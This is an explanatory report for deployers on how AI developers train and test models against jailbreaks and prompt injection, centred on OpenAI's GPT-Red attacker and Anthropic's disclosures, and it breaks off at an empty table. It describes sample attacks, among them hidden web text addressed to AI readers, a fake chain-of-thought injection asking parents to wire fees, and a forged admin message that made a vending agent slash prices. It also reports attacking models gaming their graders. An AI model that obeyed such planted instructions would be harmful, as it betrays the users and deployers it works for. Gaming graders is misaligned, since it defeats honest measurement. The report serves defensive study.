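# What AI developers disclose about adversarial training and robustness, and how deployers can use it

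## Adversarial training, robustness tests and how to read their numbers

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to write and answer questions. Increasingly, it also acts as an agent that opens web pages, reads email, runs code or buys things on a person's behalf. Hostile text can make such a model misbehave, so the companies that train the most capable models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known) harden them against it before release and test how often such text still works. Robustness is how well a model or system keeps to its intended behaviour when someone tries to make it fail.

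These companies are the developers. A deployer is an organisation that uses a model in its own work or products, such as a hospital that lets an agent sort its correspondence. When an attack succeeds, the deployer and its customers suffer much of the harm. But the deployer had no part in training the model and can rarely afford tests on a developer's scale, so it depends heavily on what the developer publishes.

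The fullest of these publications is usually the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 runs to more than 150 pages, about seven of them on prompt injection. A model card serves much the same purpose and is usually shorter. Some developers also publish safety-framework reports, which assess a particular model against the developer's own rules on severe risks, and research posts, which explain a method and need not coincide with a release. One such post, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), describes an attacking model that OpenAI uses in training. Developers also revise what they have published, so a robustness figure is usable only with a date and a model version. OpenAI released its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September 2026 and by 29 September had logged six changes, including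 corrected scores on a health test that it had misconfigured.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input meant to get help that the developer has trained the model to refuse. Suppose a tutoring model refuses to write pupils' essays. A pupil attempts a jailbreak if they ask it for a short story in which a character reads an entire essay aloud.

A prompt injection is an instruction meant to override those of higher authority. It is direct when the user types it. For example, a railway company has told its assistant to discuss only train travel, and a customer writes that the earlier instructions no longer apply and that the assistant should write a poem about cheese. An injection is indirect when it is in content that the model reads while working. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a lasagne recipe, and the web page contains white text on a white background telling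 any AI reader to call the recipe the best in Europe. The agent follows that instruction in its summary. The user has done nothing wrong and does not know about the attack.

Developers define prompt injection differently. OpenAI includes both direct and indirect attacks. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic defines it as a malicious instruction hidden in content that an agent processes, and reports direct injections and jailbreaks only as part of a combined score. The mix of direct and indirect attacks in a test can change the result substantially. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran a public competition in March and April 2025 in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models across 44 simulated deployments. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%.

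The right response also differs. A model can defeat a jailbreak by refusing, but an agent that meets an indirect injection should ignore the planted instruction and still finish the job. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) stress this point in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. For each defence, they measure how often the attack succeeds, how often the agent completes the user's task under attack, and how often it completes the task when there is no attack. The completion rates matter because a useless agent that abandoned every task at the first odd sentence would still get a perfect score on attack success.

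### Training a model on attacks

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks made to defeat it, so that it learns to resist them. People or an attacking program look for inputs that make the current model fail, and the developer trains the model to respond properly to those inputs. Most of the old attacks then stop working, so the attackers search for stronger ones, and the developer trains again. With GPT-Red, OpenAI automated the search by training an attacker and defenders against each other.

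The idea is older than chatbots. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set it out for image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by altering a picture so slightly that a person sees no change. They borrowed a form from robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics concerned with planning for the worst case, and stated the aim of training as

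$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\ x+\delta,\ y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a picture and $y$ its correct label, drawn from the data $D$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, $\delta$ for the attacker's alteration, $S$ for the set of alterations the attacker may make, and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted alteration that makes the loss largest for each picture. The outer minimisation is the training, which chooses the parameters that make the average of those largest losses as small as possible.

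If the loss is small for every alteration in $S$, no permitted attack works, but the formula guarantees nothing about alterations outside $S$. Even inside $S$, the guarantee depends on finding the true worst case, which nobody can do exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues searched for it by following the gradient of the loss, and for some pictures restarted the search from 100,000 random points. The searches kept ending at similar loss values, which is decent evidence, though not proof, that the same method would not find a much worse alteration. Their best network for handwritten digits stayed more than 89% accurate against the strongest attacks they tried, and the one for small colour photographs stayed 46% accurate.

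Both steps are harder with language models. Nobody can write down $S$, since an attacker can reword, translate or reformat an instruction in endless ways without changing its purpose. The developer trains on whatever attacks its attackers happened to find, and a model can learn to resist those by recognising their surface features. He and colleagues found this weakness in existing training-based defences against indirect injection. The designers of those defences had built their training examples from a handful of hand-written templates, and rewordings that kept the attacker's aim but avoided the familiar phrasing succeeded. A stronger attacking program does not solve the problem by itself. If it is rewarded only for success, it tends to repeat an attack that already works, and thousands of new training examples may add very little variety.

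He and colleagues responded with an attacker that also earns reward for using new strategies, and a defender that reasons at each step about whether its next action serves the user's request. Across six adaptive attacks, the average attack success rate fell to 2.92% on one model and 3.75% on another. The designers tested their own defence, but the results suggest that covering more kinds of attack in training broadens a model's resistance.

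In mid-2026, adversarial training against varied attacks was standard practice but still a flawed defence. Developers have made successful attacks much more laborious, but skilled people and good attack programs still get through consistently. Changing that may require both larger-scale training and better training algorithms. Anthropic conceded in the Opus 4.5 card that determined attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses would probably do better than its figures showed.

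Partly for this reason, developers do not rely on the model alone. They put safeguards around it, such as a classifier that screens inputs or blocks an action before it takes effect. Unlike adversarial training, these safeguards do not change the model, so they can be added, replaced or switched off separately. Published results may cover the model alone or the model with its safeguards. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in the GPT-6 Astra card on the model without its production safeguards. Anthropic reported both for Claude Opus 4.5 in a web browser, in a test that gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment. Of the attacks the model encountered, 8.0% succeeded against the model alone, 7.6% with an older set of safeguards and 1.4% with an improved set. The improved set belongs to Anthropic's own browser extension, so a deployer that builds its own browser agent on the same model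 has no grounds for assuming the 1.4% rate.

### What a success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed, so interpreting it requires knowing what counts as an attack. Gray Swan's 2025 competition had three very different success rates, depending on the unit counted. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000 worked, or 3.4%. The average rate per session, which could include several messages, was 12.7%. The rate per forbidden behaviour was 100%, because attackers got every model to commit every targeted violation.

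Developers mostly report attack success rates per attempt or per scenario. VentureBeat explains the two with Anthropic's browser test of a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, in which professional attackers had ten tries in each of 129 web environments. The per-attempt rate is the share of all tries that worked. The per-scenario rate is the share of environments in which at least one try worked. If one try succeeded in each of 13 environments and all others failed, the per-attempt rate would be 13 in 1,290, or 1%, and the per-scenario rate would be 13 in 129, or 10%. A success rate within $k$ attempts is a per-scenario rate given with the number of tries the attacker was allowed, often written as "k=10" or "k=100".

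Some developers instead report a defender success rate, the share of attacks that fail. In the Astra card, OpenAI reported that this rate, averaged per query on indirect injections, had risen from 96.23% for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 99.79%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the same Sol result as a 3.77% attack success rate. OpenAI also uses a much stricter version for jailbreaks, in which the model passes at a budget of $n$ attempts only if it withstands all $n$, so two defender success rates from the same card can measure quite different things.

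Attack success rates also depend on what counts as a success and who or what grades the outcomes. In a later Gray Swan competition on indirect injection, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) required an attack to reach its harmful goal and also meet further conditions of the scenario, such as concealing from the user what had happened. A looser rule would have produced higher rates from the same attempts. In its browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic used another of its models to grade the outcomes. It noted that this grader sometimes marked failed attacks as successes but very rarely missed real successes, so the published rates tend to be too high.

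Small tests can also produce misleading results. In the desktop test in the Opus 4.5 card, attackers with 200 attempts had a success rate of 85.7% against the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 without safeguards and 92.9% with them, so the safeguards appeared to help the attackers. Those percentages equal 12 and 13 out of 14, and every other 200-attempt figure in the table is also a whole number of fourteenths, so the difference is probably due to a single scenario.

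### Static, adaptive and held-out tests

A static test uses a fixed set of attacks prepared in advance. It takes few resources to run, and anyone with access to the set can repeat it on the next model, which makes it good for catching a decline between versions. It has two built-in biases. First, a developer may have trained the new model on attacks much like those in the set. Second, the attacks usually come from successes against older models, so the way they were chosen makes those models look worse. OpenAI acknowledged this second bias in the Astra card's static jailbreak test, whose prompts it had generated to defeat its earlier models.

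An adaptive attacker changes its attack according to how the target responds. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defences, most of them at success rates above 90%, although rates near zero had originally been reported for the majority. The gap was smaller in a comparison by He and colleagues, which covered seven defences and an undefended model. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the success rate of the strongest attack on each averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. The static figure covers 420 cases, though, and the adaptive one a subset of 40 that the researchers had picked as vulnerable, so some of the gap may come from the choice of cases.

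Attacks can also be more or less adaptive. An attacker allowed to revise its text 200 times is harder to defend against than one allowed ten tries, and a person who has spent a week studying one product may be harder still.

A held-out attack, or a held-out source of attacks, is one that the developer kept out of training to see whether resistance carries over to something new. A held-out test can be static or adaptive. Half the prompts in OpenAI's static jailbreak test came from an attacking model that had supplied no training data, and the adaptive attackers in its multi-turn test were also held out. It helps to check exactly what the developer held out, because success against a familiar attacker in a new setting is weaker evidence of general robustness than success against an unfamiliar attacker. In the GPT-Red post, for example, OpenAI reported results on held-out environments, but the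 attacker was GPT-Red, the same program that had produced attacks for training.

### A worked example: Claude Opus 4.5

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published a chart of results on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures, whether by people or programs, and this benchmark is a static test that reuses attacks from the 2025 competition. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, transcribed the attack success rates for the model in its thinking mode as 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within a hundred. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the same numbers. The system card charts this benchmark twice, once for indirect injections alone and once with direct injections and jailbreaks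 added. The launch chart is titled only "Susceptibility to prompt-injection style attacks", so it is unclear which set of attacks its figures cover.

How should one get from the first number to the others? If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$. If the attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

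$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p$ at 4.7%, this gives about 38% for ten attempts, a little above the reported 33.6%, and 99% for a hundred, far above the reported 63.0%.

The formula went wrong because it treats 4.7% as the chance of success in every scenario, when it is an average over scenarios of unequal difficulty. In the competition that supplied the attacks, success per session ranged from 4.2% for direct attempts to trigger prohibited actions to 36.8% for indirect ones. As a hypothetical example, if 37% of scenarios were immune to every attack in the set and each attempt had a 7.46% chance in the other 63%, the average would still be 4.7%. But extra attempts would never succeed in the immune scenarios, so the share of scenarios with at least one successful attack would level off at 63%.

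| Attempts allowed | Reported for Opus 4.5 | 4.7% in every scenario | 7.46% in 63% of scenarios, none in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The same thing happens with any spread of difficulty. For $k$ of two or more, the curve of $1-(1-p)^k$ against $p$ bends downwards, because its second derivative, $-k(k-1)(1-p)^{k-2}$, is negative for every $p$ below 1. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the curve's values across the scenarios is then lower than its value at the average $p$, unless all the scenarios have the same $p$.

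The close fit in the last column does not establish that 37% of the scenarios were immune, because other mixtures would pass through the same three points. The attempts may not have been independent. Many attacks in the competition were near copies of one another, and when one copy fails the next will probably fail too, which also keeps the curve low.

An adaptive attacker has the opposite effect, because it learns from each failure and its later attempts are better than its first. Which effect is larger has to be measured. In the coding test in the Opus 4.5 card, an adaptive attacker succeeded on 0.7% of single attempts against the model in standard mode and in 17.5% of cases within 200 attempts, where the formula would predict about 75%. More recent results also fall short of the formula, but by less. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces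 figures in which the attack success rate rises from 0.2% at one attempt to 2.0% within 15 for Claude Opus 5, against a predicted 3.0%, and from 0.5% to 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, against 7.2%. These figures come from a different benchmark, so the drop from 63% to 2% does not measure progress.

A single-attempt rate is therefore a poor basis for estimating what a persistent attacker could do, and a rate published for a realistic number of attempts is much more useful to a deployer. That number can be large. As Anthropic pointed out in the Opus 4.5 card, one malicious instruction on a public web page can reach any agent that reads the page, so the attacker gets another try with every visit. The probability of a breach in use also depends on how often anyone attacks and on what the agent has permission to do, so none of these rates is a measure of that probability.

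## What developers say about how they train for robustness

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, is more than 190 pages long. Its summary of training says that the model "underwent rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" to align its behaviour with Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants the model to have. This general description of safety training doesn't tell a deployer whether the model was trained on emails containing malicious instructions, or how it was trained to respond to them.

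Developers that describe their training method give more specific information, including who or what writes the attacks, what behaviour is rewarded, and which attacks are kept back for testing. They may also report how much data and compute (processing time on specialised chips) the training takes, and whether it makes the model less capable or more prone to over-refusal, which means turning down legitimate requests. These details affect how informative a test score is.

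### How GPT-Red learns to attack

OpenAI answers most of these questions for GPT-Red. Besides its research post, OpenAI published a technical paper on the model in July 2026. According to the paper, collections of attacks from human red-teamers, other language models and real abuse are too small to teach a model general resistance, so OpenAI built GPT-Red to produce varied attacks in much larger numbers.

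In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to write a PDF agenda for a youth flag-football camp. The agent searches the web and gets a result that GPT-Red has tampered with. The planted text reads like the agent's own notes. It mixes plausible remarks about where to save the file with a requirement that the agenda tell parents to wire their registration fees to a specific bank account. GPT-5.1 put the account number in the agenda, while GPT-5.6 recognised the injection and ignored it. OpenAI calls this a fake chain-of-thought attack. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and the attack works when the model mistakes planted text for its own earlier reasoning.

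OpenAI trains GPT-Red by self-play, in which an attacker and several defenders learn at the same time by competing. One round goes as follows:

1. The training program selects a task, a set of files and a defender model.
2. It selects the place where the attack will go, usually the output of one tool, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside server.
3. GPT-Red writes an attack to a file, tries it on the defender, reads what happened and revises it. It submits a final version when it is satisfied or runs out of time.
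4. Automatic checks look for breaches of the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The program inserts a valid attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. Graders score both sides.
7. Reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score, updates the attacker and the defender.

The trial runs in the third step make a large difference. In a separate experiment with an untrained attacker, OpenAI compared many independent attempts with the same number of sequential attempts, each informed by the last. The sequential attempts succeeded more often, and the gap widened as the number of attempts increased. GPT-Red can also write code that tests several variants of an attack at once, and it learned to find a secret PIN by narrowing the range with successive queries.

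For indirect injections, GPT-Red earns a reward if its attack stays within the rules and reaches its goal. The defender earns a reward for ignoring the planted instruction and completing the user's task, so it gets nothing for abandoning the task. Both sides can lose a round, for example when the defender resists the attack but fails to complete the task. Direct injections are closer to a contest with one winner, because many involve rules a program can check, such as never revealing a PIN. For jailbreaks, a rubric measures how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. GPT-Red is trained to raise that score, and the defender is trained to lower it by refusing or giving safe help.

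Attacking models exploit the graders as well as the defenders. In one direct-injection task, the system message banned symbols and pictograms, and an attacking model succeeded by prompting for a reply in Chinese, which the checking program counted as a violation. OpenAI says its attackers often exploit ambiguous edge cases like this, so some recorded successes reflect flaws in the test. OpenAI also had to add a filter to the jailbreak tasks, because attackers could otherwise have scored by pasting in forbidden material and prompting the defender only to translate it.

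**Threat models.** Each environment has a threat model that defines what the attacker can see and change. GPT-Red may alter one tool response or a few unprivileged files, such as one result in a search task or a downloaded market report in a slide-making task. It may not alter files that hold the user's standing instructions. In the adversarial training formula given earlier, $S$ was the set of alterations open to the attacker. OpenAI cannot list everything in $S$ either, but it limits where the attacker can write and sometimes the length and format of what it writes.

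These limits make GPT-Red stronger than a real attacker in some ways and weaker in others. After a trial run, it sometimes sees the defender's full transcript, often with the probabilities the defender gave to each piece of text. A real attacker would rarely get either. But GPT-Red works through one tool response or one small set of files, while a determined attacker might control a web page, an email account and a calendar invitation at once.

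To get enough variety, OpenAI converted the tasks it already used to train its models' ordinary abilities into environments. These cover web browsing, email and calendars, calls to arbitrary software functions, and coding. Some use images. GPT-Red can call an image generator, and in one case it produced a convincing coffee-shop receipt with a malicious web address in the design.

### Why OpenAI uses many defenders

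In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attack. He and colleagues addressed the same problem by giving their attacker extra reward for new strategies. OpenAI instead gave its attacker many defenders with different weaknesses. In one run with nine fixed defenders, OpenAI took the attacks that had worked against each defender and replayed them against the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker was adapting to each defender rather than using one trick that beat them all.

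Training the defenders alongside the attacker also helps. OpenAI found that attackers trained against fixed defenders became good at beating those models but worse at beating others. When both sides learned, the attacker's success rate rose each time it found a new kind of attack, then fell as the defender learned to resist it. The attacker tried crude commands to ignore earlier instructions early in training, and fake chains of thought only later.

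The best evidence that self-play itself makes models more robust comes from a small experiment on direct injections. OpenAI trained a smaller GPT-5-series model against three kinds of attacker: a fixed one, a fixed one that could query the model and revise its attacks, and one that learned through self-play. On held-out tests, the model trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

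For the full run, OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it against a range of past models up to and including GPT-5.5. The run used about as much compute as reinforcement learning for a recent production model in the GPT-5 series. OpenAI calls it the largest published safety run of its kind.

### GPT-Red against people and products

The main comparison between GPT-Red and human red-teamers uses scenarios that OpenAI recreated internally from a competition on indirect injection run by Dziemian and colleagues. OpenAI reported that, with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%.

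Some of that gap comes from GPT-Red's tools rather than its special training. According to the paper, an ordinary GPT-5.5 that wrote a single attack without seeing the target's response did about as well as the humans, and it did much better once it could query the target. GPT-Red beat that version too. This is good evidence that a trained attacker with query access can search a given scenario more thoroughly than people did. It is weaker evidence about the ability to think of new scenarios, and OpenAI cautions that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red never considers. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that human researchers "consistently outperform automated systems at discovering creative attack vectors". This is compatible with OpenAI's result, because OpenAI gave GPT-Red the goal and the place to attack, and choosing those is a good part of a human attacker's creativity.

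OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on a live AI agent that ran a vending machine Andon Labs had installed in OpenAI's office. The agent talked to customers on Slack, tracked stock, set prices and ordered goods. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. The attack that changed the price used fabricated metadata to look like a message from a trusted administrator. The test covered only one system, but it shows that attacks developed in a simulation can work on a live agent that the attacker only partly understands. A deployer that publishes a detailed description of its agent may make it easier for attackers to prepare in the same way.

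In another test, GPT-Red attacked a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini and tried to extract private data in ten held-out scenarios. GPT-5.5, with the same tools but without GPT-Red's training, did about as well on the easier scenarios but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. OpenAI ran each attacker only three times, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact size of the gap.

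### What the training did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI trained GPT-Red against models other than GPT-5.6. After that training was finished, it used GPT-Red to generate injections and mixed them into GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. OpenAI sorted some of these attacks by how often they worked against a defender model, trained on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out one dataset from each domain, such as web search or function calling, and the whole domain of agentic coding.

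The largest reported gain was on fake chain-of-thought attacks. OpenAI says in the post that these succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models. For one set of such attacks, the paper gives defender success rates of 5.2% for GPT-5.1 and 95.9% for GPT-5.6, or attack success rates of 94.8% and 4.1%. OpenAI also reports that Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections and that, on the hardest direct-injection benchmark, it failed a sixth as often as the best production model from four months earlier. On the recreated competition scenarios, GPT-Red's indirect injections succeeded in under 4% of attempts. Comparing this with the earlier 84% overstates the improvement, because the 84% counts scenarios rather than attempts.

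GPT-5.6 did less well on held-out attacks and domains. OpenAI reports that its average defender success rate rose during training to more than 50% on every set and to 89% on the best one, so between about a tenth and a half of those attacks still worked. Ordinary attacks should succeed less often, because OpenAI chose some of the held-out attacks for their strength and grading errors can keep even a perfect model below 100%. In the post, by contrast, OpenAI says that Sol scored above 97% on several benchmarks of attacks in developer tools and browsing. For deployers of coding agents, the held-out results may be more informative, because they show how well the training carries over to attacks and settings that the model has not practised on.

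The very low rates also come from tests with GPT-Red, the attacker that supplied the training data. GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks during the tests, which made them a real challenge, but it had trained only against older models. A fairer test would train a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6 and then measure its success, but neither the paper nor the post reports one. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from the competition, after OpenAI corrected a grading mistake. Those attacks didn't come from GPT-Red, but they were a fixed set written against older models.

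### What OpenAI leaves out

The main gap is that OpenAI did not publish results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks (an ablation). GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways, and a more capable model might be better at spotting an injection even without that training. The small self-play experiment makes OpenAI's explanation plausible, particularly for direct injections, but it cannot show how much of the production model's improvement came from GPT-Red.

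Comparing GPT-5.6 with its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.5, does not settle the matter, because GPT-5.5 had also been trained against GPT-Red. Earlier versions of GPT-Red supplied attacks for several models, beginning with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the post. When Anthropic tested a different set of indirect injections, Sol was hardly more robust than GPT-5.5, with attack success rates of 20.0% and 20.8% respectively within 15 attempts. This raises the possibility that the last and largest round of training helped much more against GPT-Red's attacks than against attacks from other sources.

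OpenAI gives GPT-Red's compute only relative to other training runs, and it does not state how many attacks it used to train GPT-5.6 or what share of the model's training they made up. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI says it used over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on many forbidden requests. That is roughly a thousand of Nvidia's A100 chips running for 29 days. However, this compute was used to test safeguards, so the figure does not show how much was used to train GPT-Red.

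The claims about side effects are equally hard to check. OpenAI says it measured general capability and over-refusal and found that "all normal capabilities remain unaffected". The post gives no figures, and the paper mentions measuring over-refusal but doesn't report the result. The claim is believable because training rewarded the defender for finishing the user's task, so a defender that refused everything would have done badly. A deployer that handles suspicious-looking but legitimate text, such as a security firm that analyses phishing emails, would still want to run its own tests.

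OpenAI also acknowledges that GPT-Red has had less training on images, on attacks spread over several turns and on jailbreaks. The evidence for the method is therefore strongest for prompt injections in text.

### Less detail on GPT-6 Astra

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI says it continued to scale up the GPT-Red approach against prompt injection. The system card gives no new details about the attacker, the rewards or the amount of training. It attributes better resistance to jailbreaks to "new robustness safety training techniques" but does not describe them. *Path to Astra* also credits new training techniques, in almost the same words, with making the model refuse cyber abuse more reliably. OpenAI published a detailed method in July but went back to general mentions by September, at least for jailbreaks.

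The card does describe one new behaviour. OpenAI trained Astra to decline a wider range of requests that have both harmless and harmful uses when they come from users whom OpenAI flags as potentially high-risk. This limits over-refusal for everyone else, but two people can get different answers to the same question. A deployer that tests Astra from an ordinary account will not see how it responds to flagged users.

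OpenAI reports more about over-refusal for Astra than it did for GPT-5.6. A chart in the card shows Astra handling harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 while helping more with legitimate ones. But the chart reflects all of Astra's safety training, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training on attacks.

Later models do not automatically keep these gains. OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol after it saw jailbreak resistance get worse, according to a system card passage reproduced in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi. OpenAI describes GPT-Red as the start of a flywheel, in which each model helps make the next one more robust. The drop in jailbreak resistance does not refute that, because GPT-Red practised so little on jailbreaks, but deployers should not assume that a newer model is more robust.

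### Anthropic's training and its separate classifiers

Anthropic describes its prompt injection training in one paragraph of a post on browser agents, published with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Anthropic says it uses reinforcement learning, exposing the model to injections in simulated web content and rewarding it for identifying malicious instructions and refusing to comply, even when they look authoritative or urgent. This counts as a described method because it includes the setting and the reward. Anthropic does not say whether people, templates or an attacking model produced the injections.

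Anthropic also doesn't say in the post whether the model had to finish the user's task to earn the reward, as OpenAI's defenders did. It may well require this, because a browser agent that stopped at every suspicious page would be a poor product. The only training setting Anthropic mentions in the post is web content. It also tests its newer models on coding and desktop tasks, but it is unclear whether the training covers those.

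The Opus 5 card explains the tests in far more detail than the training. Anthropic says that it kept the 129 browser environments out of Claude's training, but it does not say whether the kinds of attack in them were new to the model. In the same test, without safeguards and with thinking switched on, attacks succeeded in 0.93% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 and 29.7% against Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model. The difference probably has something to do with how Anthropic trained the two models, but its discussion of the test does not explain it, so a deployer cannot predict whether the next model will be more or less robust.

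Anthropic gives a rare indication of the scale of its reinforcement learning. It ran an automated review of about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of Opus 5's training, across thousands of environments, to look for bad habits the model might have picked up. It does not say how many of those episodes contained an attack. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi finds no meaningful difference between the training summary in the card for those newer models and the summaries in earlier cards.

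Anthropic says more about the safeguards around the model, some of which also involve training on attacks. Its Constitutional Classifiers, which target jailbreaks, are trained on generated attacks and are separate from the main model. For browser agents, Anthropic uses classifiers to scan all untrusted content for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons, and adjusts the model's behaviour when they detect an attack. By the time of Opus 5, some products had two layers of defence, and an attacker had to get past both. Probes inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, and a second classifier can block a dangerous action before it is carried out.

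Classifiers can also block harmless requests, and testing the model alone does not reveal this. For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic temporarily chose a wider safety margin against jailbreaks in its cyber safeguards while it worked to reduce the classifiers' false positives. The model itself rarely refused harmless requests in Anthropic's tests. A security team using the product might still find legitimate work blocked, and retraining the model would not fix that.

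### The disclosures side by side

In the table, "not disclosed" means that the documents named in that row do not contain the answer. "Not checked" does not indicate whether the developer has published an answer.

| Model and documents | Source of attacks | What earns a reward | Held out | Effect on capability and over-refusal | Data and compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6: OpenAI's GPT-Red paper and post, July 2026 | GPT-Red | Attacker: a valid attack that reaches its goal. Defender: resisting and finishing the task | Stronger half of some attacks, one dataset per domain, all agentic coding | Described as unaffected, without figures | GPT-Red's compute relative to other runs; data not disclosed |
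| GPT-6 Astra: OpenAI's system card, September 2026 | GPT-Red approach for injections; other attackers for jailbreaks in part | Not disclosed for the new techniques | Some jailbreak attackers | Less over-refusal than earlier models, for safety training as a whole | Not disclosed |
| Claude Opus 4.5: Anthropic's browser post, November 2025 | Not disclosed | Identifying injections and refusing to comply | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
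| Claude Opus 5: training and injection sections of Anthropic's system card, July 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 129 browser environments | Not disclosed for robustness training | Not disclosed |
| Google, Meta, xAI, Amazon, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

Before OpenAI released GPT-Red, Google had published a defence in its 2025 paper, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. The defence includes adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on attacks. OpenAI groups the paper with earlier work that relied on prompted attackers or trained attackers for narrow goals in few environments. OpenAI is a competitor, but its summary is informed, since Christopher Choquette-Choo and Milad Nasr co-wrote both companies' papers. Google has since released a safety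 report with its newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, as thezvi notes in *AI #190*, which may give deployers considering Gemini a more current account of its training.

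## What developers report from their own robustness tests

In spring 2026, VentureBeat tried to compare four developers' attack success rates, as a deployer choosing a model might, and found that no two had measured the same thing. Anthropic reported prompt injection results for Claude Opus 4.8 on four surfaces, the settings where an agent encounters untrusted content: general tool use, coding, desktop control and web browsing. OpenAI covered one surface for GPT-5.5, the connectors that link a model to other applications. Google claimed that Gemini 3 was more resistant than earlier models but published no injection rate. Meta's figures are mainly evidence about two guardrail programs, which together cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75% on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 97 agent tasks.

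Comparing developers' robustness figures can mislead when their tests differ. Anthropic's most quoted figure was a 31.5% attack success rate for Opus 4.8 in the browser, and OpenAI's was a robustness score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5. Anthropic used professional red-teamers in the 129-environment browser test described earlier, while OpenAI used known attacks on connectors. If OpenAI's score is the share of attacks the model resisted, 3.7% succeeded, less than an eighth of the rate for Opus 4.8. This difference may reflect the tests more than the models.

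OpenAI's score is more useful for comparing its own models. The previous model, GPT-5.4-thinking, scored 0.998, so on the same reading the attack success rate rose about eighteenfold in one generation, from 0.2% to 3.7%. OpenAI published both scores but, according to VentureBeat, did not present the lower score as a regression.

Parts of the comparison need correcting or are out of date. VentureBeat wrote that Meta had no card for a closed model, but the comparison's Meta column covers only the open-weight Llama models and their guardrails. It leaves out Muse Spark, a newer Meta model that Anthropic had tested by July 2026. For a deployer considering Muse Spark, Meta's safety report on that model is a better starting point. The Google column covers Gemini 3, so it doesn't show what Google discloses about Gemini 4.

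### Anthropic's results by surface

The 31.5% figure is for Opus 4.8 in its thinking mode, without safeguards. With safeguards on, VentureBeat reports 0.5%, taken from the May 2026 system card. In the Claude Opus 5 card of 24 July, Anthropic repeats the 31.5% but gives 0.08% with safeguards, or one success in 1,290 attempts. The rate without safeguards is the same in both, so the improvement probably comes from the safeguards. The 0.08% figure is for auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, which combines the two layers of defence described earlier.

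Without safeguards, Opus 5 resisted attacks far better than Opus 4.8. With thinking on, 3.70% of attack attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 11 of the 129 environments. The table gives Anthropic's July 2026 results for four Claude models with thinking on and safeguards off. Each cell shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded, then the number of environments in which at least one attempt succeeded.

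| Model | Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | Desktop, 200 attempts per scenario | Browser, 10 attempts per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
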